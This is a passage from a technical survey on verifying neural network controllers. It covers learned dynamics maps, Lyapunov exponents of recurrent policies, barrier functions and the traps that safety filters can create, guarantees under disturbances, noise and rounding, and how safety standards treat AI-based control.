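These scores look much less impressive given that the controllers themselves succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time. With the humanoid compressed to three numbers, the map put every start in the wanted basin and was right 89 percent of the time, because that was the share of starts that succeeded. The two-number map therefore reduced the failure rate among accepted starts only from about 11 percent to 9 percent, and it rejected 9 percent of the good starts. The pendulum result is much stronger evidence for the method, because at most about a third of all starts succeeded, but 94 percent of the accepted ones did.

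The group also restarted any training run that found fewer than two attractors, so the experiments do not test whether the method can detect when a loop has only one. The group states that the basins are not conservative estimates.

*V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) builds the map from short sequences of images. With the images compressed to three numbers, every humanoid start that the map accepted succeeded, but the map missed 27 percent of the good starts. Adding noise to the images cut the F-score, which reflects both bad starts accepted and good starts missed, from 0.84 to 0.30. The paper also defines a basin more loosely, as all the cells with some path to the attractor, so the undecided cell C in the six-cell example would belong to both basins.

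Recent theory explains when a compressed map can be trusted. Let E be the compression, f the real closed loop and g the learned map. Suppose g sends a region N into its own interior with a margin of τ to spare. Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, prove that the real system has an attractor among the states that E sends into N if, for all of those states,

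‖g(E(x)) − E(f(x))‖ stays below τ by a fixed amount

They describe checking this in practice as impossible or computationally intractable.

In one of their examples, a population model with three variables had two attractors when computed directly, but the compressed map had three. The extra attractor failed the condition, so the theorem does not establish whether it is real. The grid cells were much smaller than the errors of the learned map, and doubling the cells' width in one direction removed the extra one.

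Better training data does not entirely remove the difficulty. Gameiro and colleagues prove that a network close enough to the true map recovers any chosen finite description of the map's recurrent parts and their order. But they do not quantify "close enough", and they see no way to do so from finite data at this level of generality.

### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent requires no grid, so engineers can estimate it even for loops with very many state variables. It measures how quickly two trajectories separate if they start almost together. If δ(t) is the distance between them, the largest exponent is usually

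λ = lim (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0))

where the starting distance δ(0) shrinks to zero before t goes to infinity. A positive λ means that small differences grow exponentially, and a negative λ means that they die out. Chaos is bounded motion that has a positive exponent and never settles into an equilibrium or a periodic orbit.

For an equilibrium, λ is the largest real part of the eigenvalues. The Landajuela formula has λ = −4.68 at its resting point near the top and +4.68 at the one near the bottom. For a periodic orbit with period T and largest multiplier m, λ = ln|m|/T. The formula's 28-step rotation multiplies small errors by about 8.8 every 1.4 seconds, so λ ≈ 1.55 per second. At that rate, an error of a millionth of a radian would grow to a tenth of a radian in about 7.4 seconds. This growth makes the exact timing of the rotation hard to predict, but a positive exponent on one periodic orbit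 does not prove that the nearby motion is chaotic.

A Lyapunov function tracks one trajectory's progress towards a target, whereas a Lyapunov exponent compares two trajectories and involves no target. The unwanted rotation at energy 16, for example, has no positive exponent. Two trajectories can also separate for a while before both reach the top. With the gentle swing-up gain considered earlier, small swings near the bottom grow like e^(0.45t), so an exponent measured over the first few seconds would be positive.

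### Policies with memory

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports the memory cycles mentioned earlier, which appeared in recurrent policies trained on mazes and video games. In the mazes, the agent sees only the three-by-three patch of squares around it. When an episode ends, the environment restarts but the agent keeps its memory. After several episodes in the same maze or game level, the memory settled into a cycle that repeated from one episode to the next.

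The restarts help create this rhythm because they give the network almost the same observations each time. But the cycle can continue only if the network's actions lead to those observations again. To test this, the researchers replayed recorded observations to networks started from 100,000 random memory states. They kept only the cycles whose actions matched the recorded ones, and found such cycles only in trained networks.

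To measure stability, they slightly disturbed one copy of a run and compared it with the original over K = 1,000 steps:

λ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ ln(δ_{t+k+1}/δ_{t+k}), summed from k = 0 to K − 1

The intermediate distances cancel, leaving ln(δ_{t+K}/δ_t)/(K − 1), so the measure depends only on the first and last distances. The values were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for random networks, and the paper interprets the positive values as chaos.

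A negative value shows that a particular small disturbance had shrunk after 1,000 steps. It doesn't show that the loop is periodic, because a stable equilibrium also gives a negative value. The evidence for cycles comes from the memory plots and the replay test. A negative value also doesn't show how large a disturbance the policy can recover from. In separate tests, the policies recovered after disturbances to the environment or the memory, but these tests cover only the disturbances the researchers tried.

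Positive values also need care, because the distance between two bounded trajectories has a maximum. If they start a millionth of that distance apart, λ cannot exceed 0.014 over 1,000 steps, however fast they separate at first. A positive value shows that the disturbance grew over those steps, but it doesn't prove that the motion never settles.

All the tasks restart regularly, and the paper leaves open whether policies for continuous control would form cycles, settle at equilibria or behave chaotically. The measure also does not depend on whether the agent succeeds. An agent that walked into the same dead end in every episode and returned to that routine after a disturbance would also have a negative λ.

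## Adding limits on the state

A Morse graph shows where trajectories end up, but not which states they pass through on the way. If some states are forbidden, as with the glass shelf in the pendulum's path, a safety proof must show that trajectories avoid them as well as that they converge.

### Barrier functions

The usual tool for the second proof is a barrier function B. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use these conditions on the domain under study:

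B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
B'(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

To reach an unsafe state, a trajectory would have to cross the surface B = 0 from below, and the third condition rules that out. The proof holds for unlimited time, as long as the trajectory stays in the domain.

Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function only has to fall on one surface, so it gives no information about where trajectories settle. In one of Zhao's examples, a car drives at a constant speed of 1 and has to follow a straight line. Its state is the distance d from the line and the heading error θ:

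d' = sin θ, θ' = −u

The car starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, and it is unsafe if |d| > 5 or |θ| > π/2. The steering rule u = d keeps the quantity ½d² + 1 − cos θ constant, so the car weaves from side to side forever in a periodic orbit. The rule is still safe, because the car never gets more than 1.02 from the line or turns more than about 61 degrees away from it. With u = d + sin θ, the same quantity falls and the car settles on the line.

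Zhao and colleagues trained a controller and a barrier function together and used a solver to check the conditions. Each network had one hidden layer, with 5 neurons for the controller and 10 for the barrier. They found that controllers trained this way usually respected the safety limits but could have poor stability, so they added terms to the training loss to improve stability.

### Shrinking a certified region to fit

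Suppose a controller brings a cart to rest at x = 0, and the closed loop is

x' = v, v' = −x − v

The function V = 1.5x² + xv + v² has V' = −(x² + v²), so it proves convergence from every state. Without a wall, a cart that starts at x = 0.9 with speed 1 travels to about x = 1.2 before turning back. If there is a wall at x = 1, the cart hits it, even though V decreases the whole way.

The simplest repair is to keep only a sublevel set of V that fits inside the limit. At x = 1, V is smallest when v = −0.5, where it equals 1.25. Every state with V < 1.25 is therefore on the safe side of the wall, and trajectories cannot leave this set. This repair shrinks the certified region from the whole plane to an ellipse of area 3.51.

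The ellipse leaves out some harmless starts, such as a cart at rest at x = 0.95, which has V = 1.35 but rolls away from the wall. Adding a separate barrier function, B = x − 1, recovers this start. On the wall, v is between −1 and 0 whenever V < 1.5, so the cart is moving away and B is falling. Trajectories that start where x ≤ 1 and V < 1.5 therefore stay in that region and converge. The region is 18 percent larger than the ellipse. When both functions are neural networks, a verifier has to check both sets of conditions for the same controller, and the certificate covers only starts that satisfy both.

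A third option is a single function for reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, a task known as reach-avoid. Let g be negative inside the goal and c negative at allowed states. The score of a start is

R = min over T of max{ g(x(T)), max over t ≤ T of c(x(t)) }

R is negative exactly when the trajectory reaches the goal without first touching a forbidden state. If the goal is a ball of radius 0.1 around the cart's target and c = x − 1, R is −0.05 for the start at rest at 0.95 and about +0.2 for the start that hits the wall. A network can learn to predict R, but its predictions are not a proof. A certificate needs a function W that is at least ρ at every forbidden state and falls at some minimum rate ζ wherever W < ρ outside the goal. For the cart, V meets these conditions with ρ = 1.25 and ζ = 0.01, which guarantees that the cart reaches the goal within 125 seconds. The guarantee ends on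 arrival, so proving that the cart stays there requires a separate argument.

Many of the neural certificates described earlier already include a simple state limit. Both the one-step and the multi-step conditions keep trajectories from the certified region inside the box B, so if every state in the box is allowed, the convergence proof is also a safety proof. For the six-variable quadrotor, the two-stage method from 2025 gives an invariance proof, which is in effect a barrier proof without convergence. The method also enlarges its box during training, so an engineer with hard limits would have to stop the box from growing past them. None of its benchmarks had an obstacle inside the box.

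### What a safety filter does

Instead of retraining a policy, engineers can add a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter uses a function h that is positive inside the allowed set and zero on its edge. Whatever action the original, or nominal, controller proposes, the filter picks the closest action u for which

∇h(x) · f(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

where α > 0 is a gain. The state may approach the edge, but h can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. For a robot that moves with whatever velocity the controller commands, x' = u, the filter has a simple formula. Let η = ∇h · u_nom + αh. If η ≥ 0, the nominal action u_nom passes unchanged. Otherwise,

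u = u_nom − η∇h/‖∇h‖²

The correction points directly away from the obstacle, which can leave the robot stuck. The following example uses the same obstacle as *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021). The target is the origin, the nominal controller is u_nom = −x, and the obstacle is round, with radius 2 and centre (0, 4). Let h = ‖x − (0, 4)‖² − 4 and α = 1.

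If the robot starts at (0, 7), directly behind the obstacle, the nominal action is (0, −7). Here h = 5 and ∇h = (0, 6), so η = −37 and the filtered action is about (0, −0.83). The robot moves slowly straight down and stops at (0, 6), because the filter cancels the entire nominal action there. The filter has created an equilibrium on the edge of the obstacle. It does not create one at (0, 2), on the near side, because the nominal action there already points away from the obstacle.

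The equilibrium at (0, 6) is unstable. On the edge, the filter removes only the inward part of the nominal action. At an angle φ round from the top of the obstacle, the part along the edge is 4 sin φ, and dividing by the radius gives

φ' = 2 sin φ

A robot slightly to one side of the axis therefore slides round the obstacle, leaves it at φ = 120 degrees and reaches the target. The slide can still be slow, taking about 4 seconds if the robot starts 0.001 radians off the axis. In Tan and Dimarogonas's simulations of this obstacle with a related controller, every trajectory but one reached the origin.

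### When the robot stays stuck

A different nominal controller can turn the unstable equilibrium into a trap. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, use V = 3x₁² + ½x₂² and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). Take the nominal action −∇V = (−6x₁, −x₂), which pulls sideways much harder than down. The motion along the edge becomes

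φ' = sin φ (2 − 5 cos φ)

Near the top this is about −3φ, so the robot returns to (0, 4.5) after a small push. It also ends up there if it starts anywhere on the edge within 66 degrees of the top. There is an unstable equilibrium at 66 degrees on either side.

Whether the robot gets trapped depends on how V varies along the edge. In the first example, with V = ½‖x‖², the stuck point is the highest point of V on the edge, and the robot slides down either side. In the second, it is a local minimum. Reis and colleagues express this through curvature. If ∇V = c∇h at the stuck point, it is asymptotically stable when

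H_V − cH_h > 0

where H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives. Their theorem asks for this in every direction, which is more than necessary. In their own example, c = 3 and the difference is 6 − 3 = 3 along the edge but 1 − 3 = −2 across it, and the point is still stable.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, generalise the analysis to any Lipschitz nominal controller that would bring every start to the target without the filter. For the robot with x' = u, the new equilibria are the points where

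h(x) = 0 and u_nom(x) = δ∇h(x) for some δ < 0

In other words, the nominal action points straight into the obstacle. Neither equation contains α, so changing the gain cannot remove these points, and it does not change whether they are stable. With two state variables and one bounded obstacle, if each point is either stable or a saddle (attracting in one direction and repelling in another), there is one more saddle than there are stable points. The first example has one saddle, and the second has two saddles and one stable point, the trap.

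The trap cannot be predicted from the eigenvalues of the unfiltered loop. Swapping the two pulls to get u_nom = (−x₁, −6x₂) leaves the eigenvalues at −1 and −6, but the motion along the edge becomes φ' = sin φ (12 + 5 cos φ), so the trap disappears and only a saddle remains. Choosing the nominal controller carefully therefore works here, but not always. Mestres and colleagues construct a plant and an obstacle for which every stabilizing linear controller leaves the same stable trap.

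### Oscillating and running away within the limits

A filter can also destabilize a system by holding one quantity at its limit while another runs away. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, analyse this for a single straight limit. One of their examples is an oscillator that always settles without the filter:

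q' = v, v' = −q − 0.2v

with the limit v ≥ 0.5q − 1. On the edge of the allowed set, q' = 0.5q − 1, so q grows without bound once it is above 2. The filter creates a saddle at q = 2, v = 0, and some starts now escape to infinity without ever violating the limit.

The gain α determines which starting states converge to the target. Below α = 0.2955, an unstable periodic orbit surrounds the target. Trajectories that start inside the orbit converge, and nearly all that start outside it diverge. Above that value, the orbit no longer exists, and the trajectories that lead into the saddle form the boundary of the converging region.

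The same thing happens in a model of a test car whose filter limits the sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, to 2 degrees on one side. Without the filter, the car is stable at every speed. With the filter on, every trajectory at 10 metres per second still returns to straight driving. Above 12.9 metres per second, holding the sideslip at its limit makes the yaw rate, the speed at which the car turns, unstable. At 30 metres per second, a car that starts with no sideslip recovers only if its initial yaw rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter steers harder and harder, which keeps the sideslip within its limit while the yaw rate diverges. The model has no steering limit, but a real car does, so the filter would eventually reach that limit and fail to contain the sideslip.

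With two state variables and a finite number of separate obstacles, Mestres and colleagues prove that a large enough α rules out limit cycles. This is not true with three variables. In their counterexample, a trajectory circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, whatever the gain. The geometry is that of the trap example rotated about its axis, which turns the two saddles into a circle. For their parameters the circle is unstable, and the same calculation shows a stable trap on the far side of the sphere. The trap is the greater practical danger because a robot near the circle would either slide into the trap or escape to the target.

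Kiss and colleagues found an attracting limit cycle in a three-variable loop. The loop is stable with the filter off, with eigenvalues of −50, −100 and −150, and the equations that apply when the filter is on are also stable, with eigenvalues of −1, −2 and −5. Yet all the trajectories they computed from outside a narrow region around the target converged to the cycle. As with the kinked equilibria discussed earlier, switching between two stable linear systems can be unstable with three variables. In another example, where the nominal loop is unstable, the filtered state moves chaotically, with a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.085, and touches the limit without crossing it.

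A certificate for the policy alone does not carry over to the policy with a filter. The search for bad starting states and the Lyapunov proof must both use the filtered action.

### Remedies and their limits

The filter causes no trouble if it never acts. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the allowed set is a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function for the nominal loop, the filter stays inactive throughout and every trajectory in the set converges. For the cart, the allowed set would be V < 1.25. This again excludes some starting states, including any behind an obstacle if the sublevel set stops short of it.

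Tan and Dimarogonas fix a different fault, in a popular design that has no nominal controller. This design treats the decrease of V as a soft requirement with weight p and selects the smallest action that respects the barrier. With the plant x' = x + u, the robot can then stop as far as √(2/p) from the target, or 0.45 for p = 10. They add a stabilizing nominal controller to the calculation, which removes all the unwanted equilibria in the interior of the allowed set and makes the target locally stable, but the stuck point at (0, 6) remains.

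Reis and colleagues remove the equilibria on the edge by rotating V as the robot approaches, so that ∇V and ∇h never line up there. Their theorem assumes the plant can move in every direction, and it guarantees only that the edge has no equilibria. According to *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025), the method does not guarantee global convergence and may cause oscillations.

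No continuous controller that depends only on the robot's position can solve the problem completely, because the obstacle leaves a hole in the allowed set, like the hole in the pendulum's cylinder. A hybrid controller can, by storing the chosen direction around the obstacle. The 2025 paper describes one such method that guarantees safety and global convergence but may keep the robot out of much more space than the obstacle occupies.

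### Safety proofs without convergence

Reachability analysis starts with a set of states, computes an outer bound on where they can be a moment later, and repeats this up to a chosen time. If none of the bounds touches the unsafe set, every trajectory is safe until then. The wrapping effect makes the bounds grow, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the error may explode. The proof also doesn't cover anything after the chosen time. But if the final bound fits inside a region with a Lyapunov certificate, such as the small ellipse around the upright pendulum, the two proofs together show that every trajectory from the starting set converges.

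Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove safety for unlimited time by reusing existing proofs from control theory. Their method, VerSAILLE, begins with a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. Someone has already proved, in a logic that handles differential equations, that any controller obeying the envelope is safe. VerSAILLE turns that proof into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs:

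if the state is in the proof's invariant set, the network's action is in the envelope

A network verifier can check these conditions without simulating the plant. The conditions usually contain polynomials, which most verifiers cannot handle, so a second tool splits them into linear problems.

In Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control example, a car must never hit the car in front, which drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking, and other accelerations only when they leave enough room. The stopping distance for a closing speed v and maximum braking B is v²/(2B), so a safe envelope has to keep at least that gap. At 10 m/s with B = 5 m/s², the gap is 10 metres. They also applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, where they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the regions with counterexamples in others.

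The approach needs an envelope already proved safe, and it guarantees only the properties proved for that envelope. For example, a network that brakes as hard as possible in every state satisfies the cruise-control condition, even though its car would keep falling behind the car ahead and never settle at a following distance.

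## Testing whether a guarantee holds on the real machine

All the proofs so far, of convergence and of safety, are about equations. A real machine has friction that the model leaves out, sensors that are slightly wrong and a controller that runs on a small processor. The usual Lyapunov certificate depends on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How its failure shows | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
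| The model is exact | Slower convergence, an offset, or failures from starts near the edge of the certified region | Prove the decrease for a whole range of plants |
| The controller acts on time and at the assumed rate | An oscillation around the target that grows | Certify the slowest expected rate, with any delay as part of the state |
| The controller receives the exact state | A constant offset or constant jitter | Certify the controller together with its state estimator |
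| Nothing disturbs the machine | Motion near the target that never stops, or an escape after a large push | Bound the disturbance and prove an ultimate bound |
| Computers calculate with exact real numbers | False proofs or false violations close to the target, and small oscillations on the machine | Round every bound outwards, and verify the network that will actually run |

Near upright, the one-line pendulum formula is roughly u = −20.5θ − 3.1ω. If the controller holds each action until the next update and the rod moves exactly as the equation of motion predicts, the rod stays balanced for update intervals up to about 0.23 seconds. Delay is more dangerous, because even a controller that updates continuously loses stability if each action arrives 0.1 seconds late, which is only two of Gymnasium's time steps. An angle sensor that reads one degree too high moves the rod's resting position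 by 1.3 degrees in the opposite direction.

### How much disturbance a certificate tolerates

Suppose a disturbance w of size at most w̄ adds to the next state. If the slope of V is at most L in the region, w can raise V by at most d = Lw̄, so the decrease condition becomes

V⁺ ≤ (1 − κ)V + d

Applying this k times gives

V_k ≤ (1 − κ)^k V_0 + d/κ

The first term decays to zero, so trajectories end up where V is at most d/κ, the level at which the guaranteed fall κV equals the largest possible rise d. With κ = 0.01 and d = 0.001, this level is 0.1. If V = ‖x − x*‖², the ultimate bound on the distance to the target is about 0.32. To reduce the distance bound to 0.1, d has to be ten times smaller.

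The argument also holds only if the state stays in the certified region V < ρ. It does stay there if d ≤ κρ and no disturbed step leaves the box. If d is larger, a series of small disturbances in the same direction may move the state out of the region.

Control theorists call the general property input-to-state stability:

‖x_k − x*‖ ≤ β(‖x_0 − x*‖, k) + γ(w̄)

Here β shrinks to zero over time, and γ shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. The earlier bound for walking robots with an imperfect reduced model has this form. The full definition covers every starting state and every bounded disturbance, but a certificate for a limited region gives only a local version, which covers starting states in that region and disturbances below a limit.

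The one-variable loop from the earlier sections can show how tight these numbers are. With a disturbance, it becomes

x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(0.7x, ±0.1) + w

With V = |x| and the region |x| < 0.4, V falls by at least 5 percent per step without the disturbance, so κ = 0.05, and d = w̄. The certificate therefore holds for disturbances up to 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. This limit is exact, because a constant disturbance of 0.02 creates an unstable equilibrium at |x| = 0.4, and any larger one moves the equilibrium inside the region.

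The predicted final level is much less accurate. For w̄ = 0.01 it is 0.2, but the state ends up within 0.02 of the target. The estimate is loose because V decays slowly at the edge, as was the time limit calculated earlier for this loop. Repeating the calculation for |x| ≤ 0.2, where V falls by at least 30 percent, gives 0.033. Close to the target V halves at every step, so a third calculation gives the correct 0.02.

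If a constant push exceeds 1/14 (about 0.071), every trajectory diverges. The certificate for the undisturbed loop does not include this limit, so an engineer has to calculate it separately.

An error in the model can be harder to notice than a disturbance. Suppose that without control, the real state grows by 25 percent per step instead of the 20 percent in the model. The error is 0.05x, which is zero at the target, so the state still converges to the target. But the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 0.5 to |x| < 0.4. In a test near the target, the only sign would be that the state shrinks by 45 percent per step instead of 50. Tests on the machine should therefore include starts near the edge of the certified region, if the machine can survive a failure there.

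### Certifying a plant known only from data

One response to model error is to measure the plant and prove stability for every model that fits the measurements. Hu and colleagues do this for plants of the form

x' = A Z(x, u)

where Z is a known list of functions, such as sin θ, and A is a matrix of unknown numbers. They record T samples of the state, the action and the state's rate of change. The rates go into a matrix X₁ and the values of Z into a matrix Z₀. Without noise, A = X₁Z₀†, where Z₀† is a right inverse of Z₀. This requires at least as many samples as functions, and the samples must vary enough to tell the functions apart.

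Measurement noise leaves a set of possible plants, A = (X₁ − D)Z₀†, where D contains the unknown errors. Hu and colleagues assume a known matrix Δ with DDᵀ ≤ ΔΔᵀ and require V to fall for every such D. Since 2ab ≤ αa² + b²/α for any α > 0, it is enough that

2∇V X₁Z₀†Z + α‖∇V Δ‖² + (1/α)‖Z₀†Z‖² < 0

everywhere in the region except at the target. The first term is twice the rate of change of V under the measured model, and the other two are the price of the noise. Training adjusts α together with the controller and V, and the solver dReal then checks the result.

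Tests of the method used three simulated plants. The first was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with 300 noise-free samples. Its certificate covers a cube extending 1 unit from the origin in each direction, while the uncontrolled chaotic motion ranges much farther. The second was a levitating iron ball, with 50 noise-free samples. The controller has to keep the ball 7 millimetres from a magnet, and the certified box extends 1.5 millimetres either side of that position. The third was a pendulum, with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each measured rate.

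These guarantees replace an exact model with other demanding assumptions. The list Z must contain every term in the true equations, so the proof would not hold for a real pendulum if Z left out dry friction in the bearing. The samples came from randomly chosen states. This is easy to arrange in simulation, but a real ball falls or hits the magnet unless a controller already holds it. The engineer must also know the equilibrium. For the ball, this includes the holding voltage of about 2.8 volts, which depends on the coil's resistance and the ball's mass.

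The noise bound applies only to the recorded data. Hu and colleagues assume the finished controller runs without noise, so their theorem does not cover a gust or a faulty sensor during operation. The proof near the target also has a gap, because it needs an upper limit on the curvature of the closed-loop equations, which they estimate from sampled states. Interval arithmetic could close that gap.

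Hu and colleagues write that more samples make the condition harder to satisfy because their Δ grows with √T, though they still obtained certificates with up to 1,000 samples. But Z₀† shrinks at about the same rate if the new samples resemble the old ones, so the set of possible plants should stay roughly the same size. More data doesn't shrink the set because the bound allows all the errors to point in the worst direction at once. If the errors are independent, a statistical bound could use averaging, but the guarantee would then hold only with a stated probability.

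*Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) verifies an already trained network, assuming a linear plant and noise-free data. It puts the recorded data directly into the stability condition without first identifying the plant. Under these assumptions the data determine the plant exactly, so the method saves a step but still needs perfect measurements.

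### Guarantees that hold with a probability

If the disturbance is random, a worst-case bound may be too pessimistic, or there may be no worst case. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, calculate the probability of convergence instead. Their systems obey

dX = f(X) dt + σ(X) dB

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The expected rate of change of V is

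LV = ∇V · f + ½ Tr(σᵀ V_xx σ)

where V_xx is the matrix of second derivatives and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If LV < 0 wherever V < c, except at the target, then a trajectory from x₀ stays in that region and converges with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c

V cannot rise on average, so its average cannot exceed its starting value, V(x₀). If a trajectory has probability p of reaching the edge, where V = c, the average of V is at least pc. Therefore p is at most V(x₀)/c.

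In their main example, a van der Pol oscillator running backwards in time, the noise in each variable is half the size of that variable. One certificate uses

V = 2.24x₁² − 1.56x₁x₂ + 1.46x₂², with c = 2.32

From (0.5, 0), this guarantees convergence with a probability of about 76 percent. For a 99 percent guarantee, the system must start about ten times closer to the target than the edge of the region in the same direction. At the edge, the guaranteed probability is zero. A picture of the certified region alone would therefore be misleading about safety.

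Su and colleagues enlarge the region with a neural function W, trained on a stochastic version of Zubov's equation. The quadratic V covers the area near the target, where the network is unreliable. If W guarantees a 90 percent chance of reaching the inner region and V a 90 percent chance of converging from there, the combined guarantee is 81 percent. The region found with W was larger than the one found with a sum-of-squares method.

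In another test, they simulated 10,000 trajectories from a point outside the region of attraction of the noise-free system. More than 10 percent converged, which they interpret as evidence that noise can stabilize a system. The noise did help from that starting point, but it can also push a trajectory that starts inside the region out of it.

The theorem requires known equations and noise that vanishes at the target. Vibration and sensor noise usually persist there. In that case, one can bound the risk over a limited time. If the average of V rises by at most d in any step, the probability of leaving the region V < ρ within N steps is at most

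(V_0 + Nd)/ρ

With V₀ = 0.1, d = 0.0001 and ρ = 1, the bound is 12 percent for a 200-step episode. It reaches 100 percent after 9,000 steps, or seven and a half minutes at the pendulum's time step, and then gives no information. A certificate with a positive decay rate can give a better bound, but no bound below 100 percent can hold forever if the noise is Gaussian and acts on every variable. Such noise has no maximum size, so it will eventually produce a push large enough to break the guarantee.

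### Rounding in the verifier and on the machine

A verifier that rounds carelessly can report a proof of a false claim. The danger is greatest near the target, where V can fall very little. If V = ‖x − x*‖² and κ = 0.01, the required fall at a distance of 0.001 is 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding a number near 1 can introduce an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so calculations with intermediate values near 1 can give the wrong sign within about 0.0025 of the target. In 64-bit arithmetic, this can happen only within about 10⁻⁷ of the target.

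VNN-COMP, the verification competition whose Lyapunov benchmark was mentioned earlier, changed its rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. Previous editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it with an input slightly outside the permitted set, and the judges could accept both answers.

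The organizers now run each submitted input through a fixed version of the reference software, and the input must meet its constraints exactly. If the output meets its constraints only to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points, but the organizers do not use the result to penalize a tool that reported a proof. This is a sensible compromise for a competition, but the tolerance is too loose for checking a Lyapunov certificate, because with κ = 0.01 it exceeds the required fall in V wherever V is below 0.01.

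Borderline results can still depend on the software, since the reference calculation also rounds. The organizers also generally do not know the right answer in advance, which is a more basic limitation. When tools disagree, the organizers check the counterexample, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

The network on the machine may also differ from the one in the proof, because engineers often convert networks to 8-bit numbers to make them faster. For a torque between −2 and 2, a signed 8-bit output has levels about 0.016 apart. If zero is one of these levels, the motor is off in a small area around upright, where the rod's own dynamics are unstable. The rod drifts until the output reaches the next level, so it never settles exactly upright, and asymptotic stability is lost. Treating the rounding as a disturbance shows that the pendulum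 formula without its constant still has a tight ultimate bound, keeping the rod within about 0.03 degrees of upright, provided the controller updates quickly.

Other differences come from software that translates a network into code for the controller's hardware. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, notes that checking the final code can find translation errors that a check of the design misses. But in their experience, general-purpose tools for checking such code cannot handle deep networks. A simpler test is to run the original and converted networks on the same states and include in d the largest difference between their outputs. This finds large errors but does not prove a bound on the difference at states that were not tested.

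### Checking the decrease in recorded runs

A recorded run of the machine provides a direct test of the certificate. For each pair of successive states, an engineer can calculate

e_k = V(x_{k+1}) − (1 − κ)V(x_k)

If the model were exact and nothing disturbed the machine, e_k would never be positive. The largest positive value is the smallest d that accounts for that run, and the engineer can compare it with the limit κρ. With κ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the limit is 0.01, so a single value of 0.03 means the disturbance proof does not apply, even if the machine recovered. A steady positive value in one part of the state space suggests a model error, while scattered values suggest noise. Sensor errors also affect e_k, because V depends on the measured state.

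Passing this test does not prove that the guarantee holds, since the next run may include a larger disturbance. But the test is more informative than checking whether the machine reached its target, because it can reveal a shrinking margin before any run fails.

The hardware tests of learned gaits described earlier could not include this check because neither controller had a certificate. Hu and colleagues certified their controllers but tested them only in simulation.

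### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

Stability evidence fits poorly into the way safety engineers divide their work, because convergence is a functional requirement and safety standards mainly concern safety requirements. Fink and colleagues illustrate the difference with a temperature controller. Control engineers write the functional requirement, "The temperature should settle around 30°C". Functional safety engineers analyse the risks and then write the safety requirement, "The temperature must never exceed 60°C".

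**Process plants.** IEC 61511 applies to safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. According to Fink and colleagues, it does not cover neural networks in this role. The set of documents IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment. The standard therefore has no specific route for using a stability proof to justify a neural network as a plant's protection system.

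A conventional protection system can back up a network that only regulates the process. Fink's group describes earlier work at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, on a network for controlling a cooling tower. The verified properties concern the network's outputs, such as whether it can command a certain range of fan speeds, and verifying them does not establish that the temperature settles.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Fink and colleagues report that it recommends formal verification for high-risk systems. A checked Lyapunov certificate is evidence of this kind, so a manufacturer could include it in the argument, but the recommendation does not require a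 proof of stability. ISO listed the document as due for revision in February 2026.

**Functional safety in general.** ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not binding requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. In the second case, a simple shutdown circuit can enforce the safety limit even if nobody can certify the network. Fink and colleagues also list this report among those that recommend formal verification.

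The third edition of IEC 61508-1, the general safety standard on which industries base their own, will state how it applies to AI. BSI, the British standards body, has published the draft scope, which divides technology into three classes. Roughly, existing safety methods are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. The draft applies to class I directly and to class II only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope does not mention closed-loop stability. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The part of TS 22440 that gives examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it in April.

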